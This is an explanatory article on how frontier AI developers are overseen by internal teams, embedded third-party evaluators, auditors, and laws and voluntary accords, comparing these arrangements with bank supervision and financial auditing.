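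Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has a slightly similar job, which is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, said in September 2026 that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement suggests that working for management doesn't always stop people from speaking frankly. But the team tests techniques, and nobody has described it as reporting to the board on whether release decisions were sound.

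### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have often had little time and limited access to the models they test. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could follow a model through training and talk to the researchers every day, which would remove much of the disadvantage that separate safety staff have in finding problems.

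OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, though one commentator argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

A large consulting firm can hire and train many evaluators quickly, but it may have more to lose by upsetting a developer. Gomez and colleagues warn about conflicts of interest when auditing firms also sell consultancy or software. If Accenture makes money by helping customers use Anthropic's models, a critical finding about them could hurt that business.

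Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation themselves, point out that developers set the terms for evaluators whether or not they pay them. A developer can end a paid evaluator's contract or withdraw an unpaid evaluator's access. Citing a news report, they also say that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. They don't describe the dispute, so it is hard to tell whether the developer was protecting trade secrets or its reputation. Either way, publishing is the main power that embedded evaluators have. The SSC can delay a release without telling anyone why, but an evaluator who can neither stop a release nor publish depends on the company choosing to act on the findings.

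Developers have legitimate secrets, and a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full findings to the company and the body that licenses evaluators, and publishing a standard statement of the overall result and its limits. The company could reply and correct faults, but it couldn't suppress an important finding. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

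They would also let evaluators conclude that there was too little evidence to judge. If missing information is left out of the report, a company can improve its result by withholding records. Requiring the public statement to include "could not be assessed" gives companies less reason to withhold them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into four levels. Some of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, even an evaluator who works in the company's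 offices might not discover that someone had deleted a result before she saw it.

Evaluators with no ties to developers are also hard to find. Few people are qualified, and many of them share professional circles and views about AI risk with developers' staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit work, in either direction, though these could further reduce the number of available evaluators.

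### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic has pointed to bank supervision as a model for its embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that an evaluator with access and perhaps a right to publish lacks three things that make bank supervision work. The state pays bank supervisors, sometimes through a levy, so a bank can't stop paying them after a disagreement. Supervisors can escalate a concern in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. They also have the power to act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

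Under one proposal, developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay a supervisory team inside each company. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of ability or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Developers could begin by signing contracts. Banks in New York did this long before the law required supervision, and their clearing house examined members and sometimes expelled them.

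The objection about money is the most convincing, because it fits the Gujarat experiment, where a central fund was part of the reform that made auditors more truthful. The case for giving outsiders the power to stop releases is less clear. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss this case themselves and conclude that overseers must use the powers they have.

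Some people in the industry prefer that outside evaluators work like financial auditors, asking questions while the company keeps control of the engineering. Financial auditors can't stop a company from selling its products, but lenders and investors may withdraw their money after a bad audit opinion. A critical report on an AI model would have similar force only if customers, investors or regulators acted on it.

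An outside evaluator who can stop a release also needs supervision, because she could be wrong and the people harmed by the delay couldn't easily check her judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the contract would have to specify how much evidence she needs to stop a release and whom she answers to.

OpenAI could meet part of their objection without giving outsiders a veto, since the SSC can already delay a release. Embedded evaluators, who have inside access, could brief the SSC without executives present, and the committee could be required to answer their objections in writing before a launch. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors share unredacted reports with boards. These changes wouldn't solve the problem of who pays the evaluators, and a timid committee could still dismiss their objections as long as it gave reasons.

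| | Who appoints and pays | What they see | Can they publish? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Presumably the Foundation's board appoints; pay unclear | Mostly what OpenAI's staff tell it | Unclear | It can delay one |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | The Trust elects some directors; pay unclear | Risk Reports and updates on possible breaches | Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports | They must approve some Risk Reports |
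| Internal audit, as proposed | The company pays, and the board receives the findings | Potentially everything | Normally only to the board | No, but the board can |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses them and pays some of them | Close to what an employee sees, if developers keep their promise | In dispute | No |

### What laws and agreements require

Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign a person or team to assess whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code lets companies choose how to organise this. An internal audit unit would qualify, but the code doesn't require one, so a developer could instead give the job to somebody much closer to management.

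Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, a July 2026 law that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent third-party audits of how they assess catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Lawmakers will need to clarify what financial independence means if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Yearly audits are too infrequent to check each release, but they suit matters that change more slowly, such as whether evaluators can report a bad result without going through the research leader.

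Other American measures are weaker or unfinished. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent verification organisations but doesn't require developers to use them. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments of very large developers every six months. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator's finding could then lead to a halt, but evaluators can rarely show before a model's release that a disaster is imminent.

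On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A developer that set up all three properly would give its safety staff several ways to raise concerns without going through their managers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.
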